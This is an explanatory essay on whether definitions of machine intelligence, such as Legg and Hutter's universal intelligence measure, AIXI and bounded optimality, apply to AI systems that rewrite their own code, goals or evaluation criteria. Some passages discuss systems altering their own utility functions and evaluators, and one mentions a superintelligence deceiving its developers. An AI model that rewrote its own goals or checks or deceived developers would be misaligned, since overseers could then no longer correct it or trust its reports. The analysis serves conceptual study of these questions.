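# Do current definitions of intelligence fit AI systems that rewrite themselves?

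## What do current definitions say, and why might self-rewriting be a problem for them?

A definition of machine intelligence is a standard for deciding whether a computer system is intelligent and, usually, how intelligent it is. Researchers have proposed dozens. Many describe an agent (anything that perceives and acts) that has one program and one goal and works on a world outside itself. That description is a poor fit for a self-rewriting system, which is an AI system whose own operation changes the code, rules or weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training) that determine its later behaviour. Such a system may change how it learns as well as what it does, and in principle it could change its goal and the test by which it judges its own changes. It is not obvious what existing definitions mean when applied to such a system.

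The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, included machines that "improve themselves" among its aims. Rapaport's *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2022) puts that proposal first in its list. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines. The idea remained theoretical for about half a century, but companies are now also working on it, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names four of them.

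Recursive self-improvement, in which each round of improvement increases the capacity for the next, overlaps with self-rewriting but differs from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through a research system of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure without any one program rewriting itself. A program can also make itself worse by rewriting itself.

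### Four families of definition

Most definitions belong to one of four families:

- A system is intelligent if it thinks or behaves as a person does.
- A system is intelligent to the degree that it succeeds at achieving goals.
- A system is intelligent to the degree that it can learn.
- A system is generally intelligent if it reaches a stated level on each of a list of tasks or abilities.

The contrast between human likeness and success at goals comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose textbook has shaped how the field describes itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that they classify the aims of AI by whether the model is human performance or ideal rationality, and by whether the thing to reproduce is thinking or acting. A human-centred approach has to be partly an empirical science, because it depends on facts about how people think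 and behave. A rationalist approach defines the best thing to do and uses mathematics and engineering to get close to it. Here "rationalist" covers any definition that equates intelligence with success at achieving goals, and does not refer to the philosophical doctrine that knowledge comes from reason.

Russell's version shows the parts. Let *f* be an agent function, a rule that takes everything the agent has perceived and returns what it does. Let **E** be a class of environments and *U* a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states that the agent's behaviour produces. Write *V*(*f*, **E**, *U*) for the expected score. The perfectly rational agent is then

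$$f_{\mathrm{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E}, U),$$

the function with the highest expected score. **E** and *U* are in place before anyone compares two agents, and nothing that an agent does can alter either of them.

This family of definitions dominates among AI researchers. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Nine of the eighteen from AI researchers contain the word "goal". Legg and Hutter drew three common features from the collection: intelligence belongs to an individual agent as it interacts with an environment, it has to do with success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals across many different environments. In *Universal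 Intelligence* (2007) they turned this into a formula, the universal intelligence measure. The approach still has defenders. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* keeps the broad range of goals and environments but denies that one number could capture success across them without being arbitrary.

Definitions based on learning go back at least as far in psychology. H. Woodrow, quoted in the same collection, defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". The AI researcher Roger Schank defines it as getting better over time.

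Capability lists matter most in forecasting, where people need a target that they can recognise when a system reaches it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents several. One counts a system as high-level machine intelligence if it can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Another divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains taken from a model of human cognition. The paper also lists recursive self-improvement as a target, which a system meets when it can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development. The forecasting literature therefore includes self-improvement as one more thing a system might be able to do, which is a separate issue from how self-improvement would affect the other definitions.

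### What a system can rewrite

"Rewrites itself" covers very different changes. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, observes that a change of state is not enough for self-modification. In an ordinary dynamical system, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ), the state *x* changes at every step but the law *f* never does. In a self-modifying system, the system's organisation 𝒪 can also change from one step to the next: 𝒪ₜ₊₁ = *G*(𝒪ₜ, *x*ₜ, *W*ₜ), where *W* is the outside world. The next state then depends on 𝒪 and *W* as well as on *x*. The organisation consists of the system's rules Φ, the mechanisms *M* that can change those rules, and the criterion *N* that selects or judges the changes. Koch classifies systems by the deepest thing they change. A system in the fixed regime, such as an automaton with an unalterable transition table, changes nothing in 𝒪, even if its state changes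 constantly.

Above that come local rules. The weights of a neural network are Koch's example. In gradient-based training they change by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where θ stands for the weights, *L* for the loss (a score that training tries to lower) and η for the size of the step. The weights move. The optimiser, which is the procedure that computes the step, stays as it was, and so does the loss.

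A structural change alters a system's control rules or the mechanisms it uses to modify itself. For example, the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that does the rewriting, once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

The deepest thing a system could rewrite is the criterion for judging its own revisions. People come close to this when they choose an experience knowing it will change what they value in ways they cannot predict well. Koch finds no uncontroversial current case in machines. Training a model on human ratings changes what it pursues, but the designers, or some higher criterion they hold fixed, govern the change.

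Depth is separate from self-knowledge in this scheme. A system can change its own learning procedure with no internal representation of what it is changing, and a system with a detailed description of itself may be unable to act on it.

All of this also depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as Koch insists. If the system is only a network in training, an outside trainer is altering it, so it does not modify itself. If the system also includes the optimiser and runs it, the same process may count as self-modification. Koch adds that drawing the boundary wider changes the object under study and gives the original network no new power. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter condition, under which a system that receives its own code from outside is not modifying itself autonomously. That would probably exclude most of the coding agents that people now call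 self-improving, since someone gives them access to their own source files.

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) gives a reason to let a system change more of itself. A fixed structure limits how well the system can eventually perform. Unfreezing part of that structure can raise that limit but not lower it, because the system could always set the freed part back to its old value. The paper cautions, however, that the dynamics of learning may keep the system from getting near the higher limit.

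Most self-rewriting systems today change their scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure, while the model itself stays frozen. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N*, and the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) both describe this pattern. *SIA* (2026) is an exception that also updates the model's weights. In the best-known case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent edits its own code, but people still choose the benchmarks and the rule for selecting which agents become parents of new versions.

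### The argument against the current definitions

The case that self-rewriting makes trouble for the definitions runs as follows.

1. The definitions presuppose a boundary between the agent and the world, with the agent's program on the inside and beyond the reach of its actions.
2. They presuppose a goal that stays the same for as long as anyone judges the agent by it.
3. They presuppose a standard of rational choice that stays put.
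4. They let a score taken at one time stand for the system.
5. They presuppose a subject that persists, so that the score belongs to something.
6. Self-rewriting can remove each of these.
7. Where a system lacks what a definition presupposes, the definition may give a wrong answer about it, or none.
8. So the current definitions may misdescribe self-rewriting systems.

The supporting material comes from separate literatures, and it is much better for some steps than for others.

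In formal work, losing the boundary requires a change to the usual mathematics but does not by itself make it unusable. An agent normally has a policy π, the rule that gives its next action for every history of what it has seen and done, and no action can change π. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) allows self-modification by making each action a pair, *a*ₜ = (*ǎ*ₜ, *p*ₜ₊₁), in which *ǎ*ₜ is what the agent does to the world and *p*ₜ₊₁ names the policy it will follow next. What the agent does at time *t* then depends on πₜ, the policy in force at that moment. This adds little more than a subscript, and one can still calculate expected scores with πₜ. An agent can also change its policy without having a dedicated way to edit its own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) mentions a Mars rover that drives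 into a rock and damages its computer, so that an ordinary movement leaves it with a new policy.

Goals are a harder case. The 2016 paper also allows for an agent that changes its utility function, the rule that gives each outcome or history a number for how well it meets a goal, so *u* also gets a subscript. Suppose the utility function at step 1 rewards winning at chess, the one at step 50 rewards something else, and the agent stops playing chess well. It has failed according to *u*₁ but may be doing very well according to *u*₅₀, and "success at achieving goals" does not determine which function to use. David Poole and colleagues' definition, in Legg and Hutter's collection, requires an intelligent agent to be flexible about changing goals, but it leaves open what to conclude when the agent itself changed them.

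The standard of choice raises a problem that Koch calls the evaluative lock. Suppose a system replaces its criterion *N*ₜ with *N*ₜ₊₁. If the replacement was approved under *N*ₜ, the old criterion in that sense still governs the system. If it was approved on some other basis, that basis has to be identified and its relation to *N*ₜ explained. However, Koch's analysis also limits the problem. Any definite judgement of a revision needs some criterion that stays fixed during the judgement, even if the system revises that criterion afterwards. A self-rewriting system could therefore lack a single standard that applies across its whole history, but it would still have one for each decision.

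A test given in May measures the program as it was in May, and a list of capabilities does not cover what the program will have turned itself into by June. The system has a similar problem, because it has to test its redesigned code before adopting it. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) argued that the system would therefore need a way to test for intelligence above its own level, which the paper called an unsolved problem. But this is a lack of tests, and a definition can be sound even if nobody yet knows how to measure what it defines.

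The persisting subject is the most philosophical of the five. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that almost every substantive claim about a superintelligent system, such as that it keeps its values or may deceive its developers, assumes that it remains the same system while its features change. For ordinary software, source control, deployment pipelines and institutional records establish that sameness from outside. A system that can edit its evaluators, its model of itself and the tests for whether it is still the same system starts to interfere with whatever would connect its later states to its earlier ones. For now, source control counts against this argument, because developers who keep a record of every version can tell which program they tested.

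The argument's opening premises fit the rational-agent family of definitions far better than the rest, and even the 2007 collection contains exceptions that already consider how a system might change itself. The Encyclopædia Britannica entry counts changing oneself as one way of adapting to an environment. Peter Voss requires a general intelligence to be able to improve its own cognitive ability, and Hideyuki Nakashima holds that a system acquires the criteria for proper information processing along the way rather than having them beforehand.

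The other qualification is that step 6 describes a possibility. Present systems mostly have frozen models and criteria that people set, so the removal of the goal and of the standard of choice is still a prospect. People also change their habits, strategies and occasionally their values, and psychologists still test them without much worry. The reply has to be that self-rewriting systems differ from people enough in degree to matter. A person with a complete map of their own brain could not use it to alter a particular synapse, as Koch notes, whereas a program with write access can replace a part of itself in one step. This reply seems right for code, but it remains to be shown for values.

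### What makes a definition appropriate

Judging that a definition misdescribes something requires a view of what definitions are for. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions, which summarise how people use a word, from working definitions, which propose a use for research. He judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950 before defining probability.

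Similarity means closeness to ordinary use. A definition of intelligence has to apply to a normal human being and leave room for animals and machines, but it should not count a program that sorts a list as intelligent. Defending the current definitions by excluding anything that changes itself would fail this requirement, because it would exclude people too.

An exact definition settles whether a system is intelligent or, since intelligence comes in degrees, gives guidance on how to determine the degree. Formal definitions do this well, but Wang warns that a formula still needs an interpretation when someone applies it, and that rival interpretations make it less exact. Self-rewriting mainly harms definitions in this way. Russell's formula is precise about *V*(*f*, **E**, *U*), and becomes vague only when someone has to decide which version of a system supplies the *f* and which of its successive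 goals supplies the *U*.

A definition is fruitful if it guides research. A working definition sets the goal of a project and helps with design decisions. For a self-rewriting system, one of those decisions, perhaps the main one, is which rewrites to keep. A definition that could not help with that would be of little use to the people building the system, even if it ranked finished programs well.

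Finally, Wang values simplicity because a simpler concept is easier to use. This counts against the obvious remedy of putting a time subscript on everything and adding a clause for each kind of change.

The requirements conflict, and researchers weigh them differently, so Wang expects candidate definitions to be compared with one another rather than judged separately. A definition that fits one class of systems poorly should therefore be discarded only if a rival does better overall. Wang himself defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. He also writes that nobody can meaningfully discuss whether AI will become intelligent enough to improve its own intelligence until "improving intelligence" has a fairly clear interpretation.

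## Is it enough to judge a system by its results?

Defenders of the rational-agent definitions can reply to the argument about self-rewriting that these definitions score only what an agent achieves, not how it is built. A rewrite therefore affects the score only by changing what the agent achieves, and in that case the score should change.

Legg and Hutter judge a system only by its results, an approach they call "unabashedly functional". They disagree with R. R. Gudwin, who thinks that judging a system's intelligence means looking at its structures, processes and algorithms. The philosopher Ned Block objected to tests of behaviour because a machine could hold a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine highly intelligent if its table let it succeed across a wide enough range of environments. By the same standard, a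 program that edits its own source code should also count as highly intelligent if it succeeds across such a range.

Self-rewriting may even strengthen the case for looking at results. The AI researcher Rich Sutton considers a system goal-seeking if people understand it better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms, according to *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton. Someone who lives with a thermostat is better off thinking of it as keeping the house at a certain temperature, while a technician repairing it needs to know the mechanism. Each time a system rewrites itself, descriptions of its mechanism go out of date, but a description of its results could last much longer, especially if Steve Omohundro is right that self-improvement pushes systems towards rational choice.

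### The universal intelligence measure

In Legg and Hutter's formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent is a policy π, here one that gives each possible next action a probability. Legg and Hutter leave open what produces those probabilities, and even allow for a person pushing buttons on a keyboard. The universal intelligence of π is

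$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history so far.
- *E* is the set of all environments that have computable probabilities and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V* is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, counting from the first step.
- *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine.
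- 2 to the power −*K*(μ) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the sum of all the weighted rewards.

The formula has no separate symbol for a goal, because the environment determines what earns reward. One environment might reward winning at chess, and another might reward escaping a maze.

The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although Legg and Hutter give a longer polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They want an agent to do better on average if it generalises in the simple way.

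A small example shows how the sum works. In each of two environments, the agent can move up or down, and its *k*th action can earn at most 2 to the power −*k*, or half a point for the first action, a quarter for the second and so on. In the environment Up, every upward move earns the full amount. In Alternate, which is adapted from Legg and Hutter, an action earns the full amount only if it differs from the action before, so the first action earns nothing. Suppose the shortest program for Up takes 3 bits and the shortest for Alternate takes 5, though real ones would be longer. The weights are then 1/8 and 1/32.

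One agent, the alternator, goes up, down, up, down, and so on, whatever happens. The other, the learner, goes up twice. If the second move earns a reward, the learner keeps going up. Otherwise, it alternates from then on.

| Agent | Reward in Up | Reward in Alternate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternator | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.099 |
| Learner | 1 | 1/4 | 0.133 |

The learner loses a quarter of a point in Alternate while it finds out which environment it is in, but it still scores higher. The full measure adds infinitely many other environments to these two. Legg and Hutter therefore score Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess superbly but did nothing else, very low. They rank it below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

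The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment in the class, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works out what reward to expect from every possible course of action and takes the action with the highest expected total. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define it by first combining all the environments into a single mixture,

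$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\,\nu, \qquad \pi^{\mathrm{AIXI}} = \arg\max_{\pi} V_{\xi}^{\pi},$$

where *w* is the weight of each environment ν. Since Υ(π) is just the value of π in this mixture, AIXI comes first by definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same observation, and Legg and Hutter derived their measure from AIXI in the first place. AIXI's top score is therefore no independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. Nobody can build AIXI, because it is uncomputable, and its framework assumes an agent that cannot modify itself, as Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, points out.

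### The same behaviour with and without rewriting

Suppose that a program follows rule *A* for its first ten actions, then deletes *A*, writes rule *B* in its place and follows *B* from then on. A second program contains both rules and a counter. It never changes its code, but it uses *A* for the first ten actions and *B* afterwards. For any history *h*, both programs compute

$$\pi(h) = \begin{cases} A(h) & \text{if } h \text{ contains fewer than ten actions},\\ B(h) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

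In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is just this function. The two programs are therefore the same agent, with the same expected reward in every environment and the same universal intelligence.

In this example, a programmer supplied rule *B* in advance, but a fixed program could also match a first program that worked out *B* from its own observations. The fixed program would be an interpreter. It would hold the first program's code in memory as data, carry out its instructions, and edit the data wherever the code would have edited itself. The interpreter's own code would stay the same throughout. Ordinary computers work in much the same way, with a processor whose instruction set is fixed and a memory whose contents change. Whether this counts as a program rewriting itself or a machine updating its memory depends on where one draws the system's boundary, as Koch argued about self-modification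 in general.

The universal intelligence measure therefore requires an agent to have a fixed function from histories to actions, not a fixed program. A self-rewriting program can have such a function just as any other program can. So self-rewriting does not raise the highest score a program can reach, since a fixed program could always have scored the same. Self-rewriting may make a good policy easier to find or reduce the computation needed to run it, but the formula includes neither advantage.

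### Dividing by resources

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has used a definition that also starts from results. Under this definition, intelligence is an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, called this "efficient cross-domain optimization" in an October 2008 post.

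MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* favors judging intelligence by external performance because people can measure it without first deciding whether it comes from consciousness, brute-force calculation or something else. They can also use it to compare insects, humans and computers on one scale, and it is usually what they care about. One of MIRI's examples is whether an AI will perform well enough to improve its own abilities without human help. On this view, self-improvement is one more task that requires enough intelligence.

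Yudkowsky had made much the same assumption in an argument with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, which he recounts in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*. Lanier held that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether he would say the same of a program that rewrote itself repeatedly, built its own nanotechnology, travelled to Alpha Centauri and put up a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy). Yudkowsky thought these achievements were enough to call the program intelligent, and he treated the rewriting as part of how it achieved them.

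Dividing by resources keeps wealth from counting as intelligence. Someone given ten billion dollars could achieve far more goals in far more environments, but hardly anyone would say they had become more intelligent.

Yudkowsky measures the numerator in bits, by how rare equally good outcomes are. If only one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the agent brought about, the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization. He wanted to compare agents with different goals, and average utility cannot do that, because adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities or multiplying them by 5 leaves its preferences unchanged. The denominator is much rougher, and in *economic definition of intelligence* he admits that dividing by total resources is "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratio is the same, but he thinks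 the second is probably better designed. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence should not include resource limits. They argue that mentioning such limits is superfluous if they are an unavoidable part of reality. If the limits are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that no one would rate a rat with human-level abilities above a human because it had a smaller brain.

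This disagreement matters for self-rewriting. Suppose a program rewrites itself to run ten times faster but takes the same actions. Its universal intelligence stays the same, because the environment waits for each move however long the agent takes. Its efficiency, measured by computing time, goes up tenfold. Legg and Hutter could model an environment that does not wait by treating a program that is still computing as taking a "do nothing" action. The faster program would then have a different policy and might well score higher. Without some such change, their measure does not reflect useful rewrites that only make a program faster.

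The efficiency definition also breaks the tie between the self-rewriting program and its fixed counterparts, because the program with two rules and a counter uses extra memory and the interpreter uses extra computing time. A summary in a rerun of *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* suggests dividing instead by the amount of optimization that had already gone into the system. By that standard, a program that worked out rule *B* for itself should rank above one whose programmers wrote *B* for it, even if the two behave identically. This seems close to what impresses people about self-improvement, but applying the standard requires knowing how the program got its rules, so results alone are not enough.

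*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also counts the system's computation, which Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence ignores. It keeps this count separate from description length, which it measures on one fixed reference machine, so that it can compare how much work the same goal takes from different states of the system. It contrasts universal intelligence with AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, which limits both the length of the candidate programs and their computing time per step.

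### Limits of the equivalence

The argument that rewriting makes no difference holds only if the environment affects the program solely through observations and rewards. If a collision can damage the code directly, as with the Mars rover, the history the agent has seen may no longer determine its next action.

The measure also depends on a goal that comes from outside the agent. If the program with rules *A* and *B* stops pursuing reward after step ten, the environment still rewards the same things as before, and the measure still gives a definite score. But Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people interpret events as good or bad internally, as with the pain of touching something hot. If an agent had complete control over its rewards, they write, the framework "would become meaningless", because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum. They suggest that a more accurate framework would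 have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. A self-rewriting system would have to be unable to change that goal system.

The remaining condition is about time. *V* counts reward from the first step, so the measure scores everything a program does, including what it does after rewriting itself. The program in the example has at least three well-defined scores: one for following *A* forever, one for following *B* forever, and one for following *A* for ten steps and *B* afterwards. Legg and Hutter's measure gives the third when applied to the self-rewriting program at the start. Someone who wants to measure the present version's intelligence probably wants the first, but can get it only by assuming that the program stops rewriting itself.

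Even the score for the whole course depends on how much weight later rewards carry. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure with a fixed discount function, and they cite a bound for policies π₁ and π₂ that agree for the first *k* steps:

$$\left|V_{\nu}^{\pi_1} - V_{\nu}^{\pi_2}\right| \le \frac{\Gamma_{k+1}}{\Gamma_1}.$$

Here Γₜ is the total weight of all rewards from step *t* onwards. If the weight falls by 5 per cent at each step, the right-hand side is 0.95 to the power *k*, which is about 0.6 after ten steps and 0.006 after a hundred. So a system that behaves ordinarily for a hundred steps and then rewrites itself into a brilliant one could gain at most 0.6 per cent of the scale.

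Legg and Hutter rejected a discount rate of this kind because any single rate favours a particular time horizon. In their version, each environment determines when rewards arrive, and some give them late. Their example of the problem also applies to a system that spends time rewriting itself. One agent quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 per step. Another earns only 0.2 per step for 80 steps while it explores, then 1.0 per step from then on. After 100 steps, the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second about 36. After 1,000 steps, the totals are about 900 and 936.

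### Uncomputability and the reference machine

Nobody can calculate a universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no regularity that could be used to compress it, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. To test intelligence, Legg and Hutter suggest running the agent in a large sample of simulated environments and replacing *K* with a computable measure that includes running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops an approximation for practical testing.

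Self-rewriting makes such tests a little harder. Legg and Hutter note that if testers go through the environments in order of program length, they have to reset the agent each time so that it cannot learn the order. To reset a self-rewriting system, testers have to restore its original code, or they would be testing a different program in the fiftieth environment than in the first. This is easy if they keep a copy of the code, and on the whole the reply about definitions and tests seems right.

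The choice of reference machine matters more because it affects the definition itself. Switching to another machine changes *K* by at most a constant, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. But even a small constant can change the ranking of agents. If Up takes 5 bits on another machine and Alternate takes 3, the alternator gets 0.083 and the learner 0.063, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could happen but expected the choice between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

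Leike and Hutter later showed what can go wrong when the choice of weights is unrestricted. For any computable policy, they construct a set of weights that favours an environment which behaves normally while the agent follows that policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An AIXI that starts from these weights follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. The weights used to measure intelligence matter too. An AIXI built on one set of universal weights can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with another, and any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable set. Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure "entirely subjective". Their constructions are contrived, but excluding them requires a principled account of which machines are natural, and they saw no prospect of one.

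Work from 2026 has narrowed the problem but not solved it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) finds that for learned predictors, changing the reference machine preserves the form of an average-case guarantee, with constants that depend only on the two machines. These constants can be large. If the machines disagree by up to 10 bits, the weight of an environment can change by a factor of up to about a million. The result also concerns prediction, where the choice of machine was already less of a problem than it is for agents that act. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives a partial answer about natural machines. If some class of them has properties that are desirable for induction, that class cannot allow arbitrary weights. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one "Schelling point" machine, an option people choose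 because they expect others to choose it too. This would make scores comparable, but it would not show that the agents with the highest scores on that machine were the most intelligent.

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, object to the weights more fundamentally. They welcome judging intelligence by performance in a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. They start instead from dominance. One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one, which can be established without assigning probabilities to those states.

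Leike and Hutter also proved that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments, so we cannot call a self-rewriting system more intelligent on the grounds that its new version dominates the old one. Whenever a rewrite improves performance in one environment, the old version would have done better in another, and some choice of reference machine gives that other environment enough weight for the old version to score higher overall. The claim that a system has made itself more intelligent is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the environments and how much each of them counts. The same difficulty arises when comparing two fixed programs, so self-rewriting did not create it.

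## What changes when the program is part of the world it acts on?

A self-rewriting program and a fixed one with the same behaviour are guaranteed the same score only if the world affects them solely through observations and rewards. AIXI depends on that condition. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating the player. AIXI's actions depend on what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and says they must be larger than their environment. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of its environment, which runs it and can change it.

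AIXI's way of planning shows where the assumption comes in. Let *h* be the history so far, *e* the next percept (an observation together with a reward *r*) and ξ AIXI's mixture of environments. The value of taking action *a* is

$$Q(h,a) = \sum_{e} \xi(e \mid ha)\,\Bigl[\, r + \max_{a'} Q(hae, a') \Bigr].$$

The maximum inside the brackets stands for AIXI's own next choice. In the formula, AIXI chooses the best action at the next step and at every later one, whatever happens at this step. No environment in AIXI's class can change this, because an environment is only a rule that produces percepts in response to actions.

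### A button that overwrites the program

Suppose a program has ten steps in which to act. Pulling a lever gives a reward of 0.5 each time. Pressing a button gives a reward of 1, but it also overwrites the program with one that does nothing and gets a reward of 0. The program's calculations use the correct rewards for the lever and the button, but they are based on the assumption that its code will stay the same.

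| Plan | Reward the program expects | Reward it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever ten times | 5 | 5 |
| Press the button ten times | 10 | 1 |

The program presses the button, with a predicted reward of 10, and gets 1. It correctly predicted that the button gives 1 to anything that presses it, but wrongly assumed that it would still be there to press the button at the second step.

AIXI could avoid the button indirectly, because its class includes an environment in which all rewards stop after the first press, whatever the agent does next. If AIXI gave that environment enough weight, it would pull the lever. But it would need evidence, and the first press destroys the program that could have learned from it. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an essay that defends the model, suggests that milder experiences could provide the evidence. If AIXI noticed that its actuators sometimes failed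 to carry out its choices, it could learn that the environment interferes with them. The essay also points out that people survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate, and suggests that evolution patched the problem with pain. This is reasonable for damage that comes in small doses, but a program that loses all its code in one step gets no warning.

AIXI's formula also gives improvements the wrong value. Suppose a third action gives no reward but installs a better program. The formula already assumes that AIXI will make the best possible choice at every later step, so it assigns no value to the upgrade. Hibbard (2015) proves more generally, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that an agent will never choose to modify itself if it has the resources to calculate its optimal policy, the environment has access to it only through observations and actions,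 and it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. No replacement can be better than a policy that is already optimal. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* likewise accepts that AIXI is not a model of self-improving AI, because an optimal intelligence has no need to improve. Real programs can only approximate the optimal policy, so they may gain a great deal from an upgrade to which the formula assigns no value.

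The universal intelligence measure has the same limitation. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) illustrates it with a game called Heating Up. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking the box requires a lot of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on both the agent's action and how much it computes before acting. Soares argues that no environment in Legg and Hutter's class can represent this game, and that their measure is ill-defined wherever the universe does not divide cleanly into agent and environment.

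The game can also give different results for a self-rewriting program and the fixed interpreter that imitates it. The interpreter does extra work, so it might overheat and lose the prizes, while the self-rewriting program collects all ten. The heat example may be far-fetched, as *responses to all criticisms of aixi* says, but deadlines and computing bills are common and would have the same effect.

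### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995), published before Hutter defined AIXI, proposed a standard that accounts for the time computing takes. No agent can be perfectly rational in a non-trivial environment, because choosing the best action takes time. AI researchers had mostly studied a weaker property, that a system eventually returns the choice that would have been right when it started deliberating. A chess program can have this property and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. A system could instead try to find the best sequence of computations for each decision, but that search also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

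Russell and Subramanian's alternative, bounded optimality, applies to whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better in the same environments. As Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), write it,

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi^{M}} \sum_{q \in Q} p(q)\, u\bigl(h(\pi, q)\bigr).$$

Here Π with the superscript *M* is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, *Q* is a set of environments, and *p*(*q*) is the probability of environment *q*. Running a program π in *q* produces the history *h*(π, *q*), and *u* gives that history a score. At each step, the machine runs the program for a fixed slice of time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has no answer ready, the machine sends a default action and the program keeps computing in the next slice.

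The best program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose a good move scores 1, a passable move scores 0.4 and the default action scores 0. A thorough program needs four steps to find a good move, while a quick program finds a passable one at every step. In ten steps, the thorough program finishes two moves and scores 2, while the quick one scores 4. On a machine four times as fast, the thorough program finishes a good move at every step and scores 10, while the quick one still scores 4.

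Bounded optimality gives credit for rewrites that make a program faster, which the universal intelligence measure does not count if the environment waits for each move. Bounded optimality can also reward a program for storing a result that it will need again. *From Grind to Grasp* notes that AIXI's idealised planning leaves out this kind of reuse.

The definition does not mention self-modifying programs, but Orseau and Ring think it is reasonable to include them. Whatever such a program turns itself into is still a program that *M* can run, and the first version's score covers what all its successors do. However, *M* is outside the world, so nothing that happens in *q* can slow the processor or corrupt the memory, and a program that earned enough to buy the faster machine could not use it.

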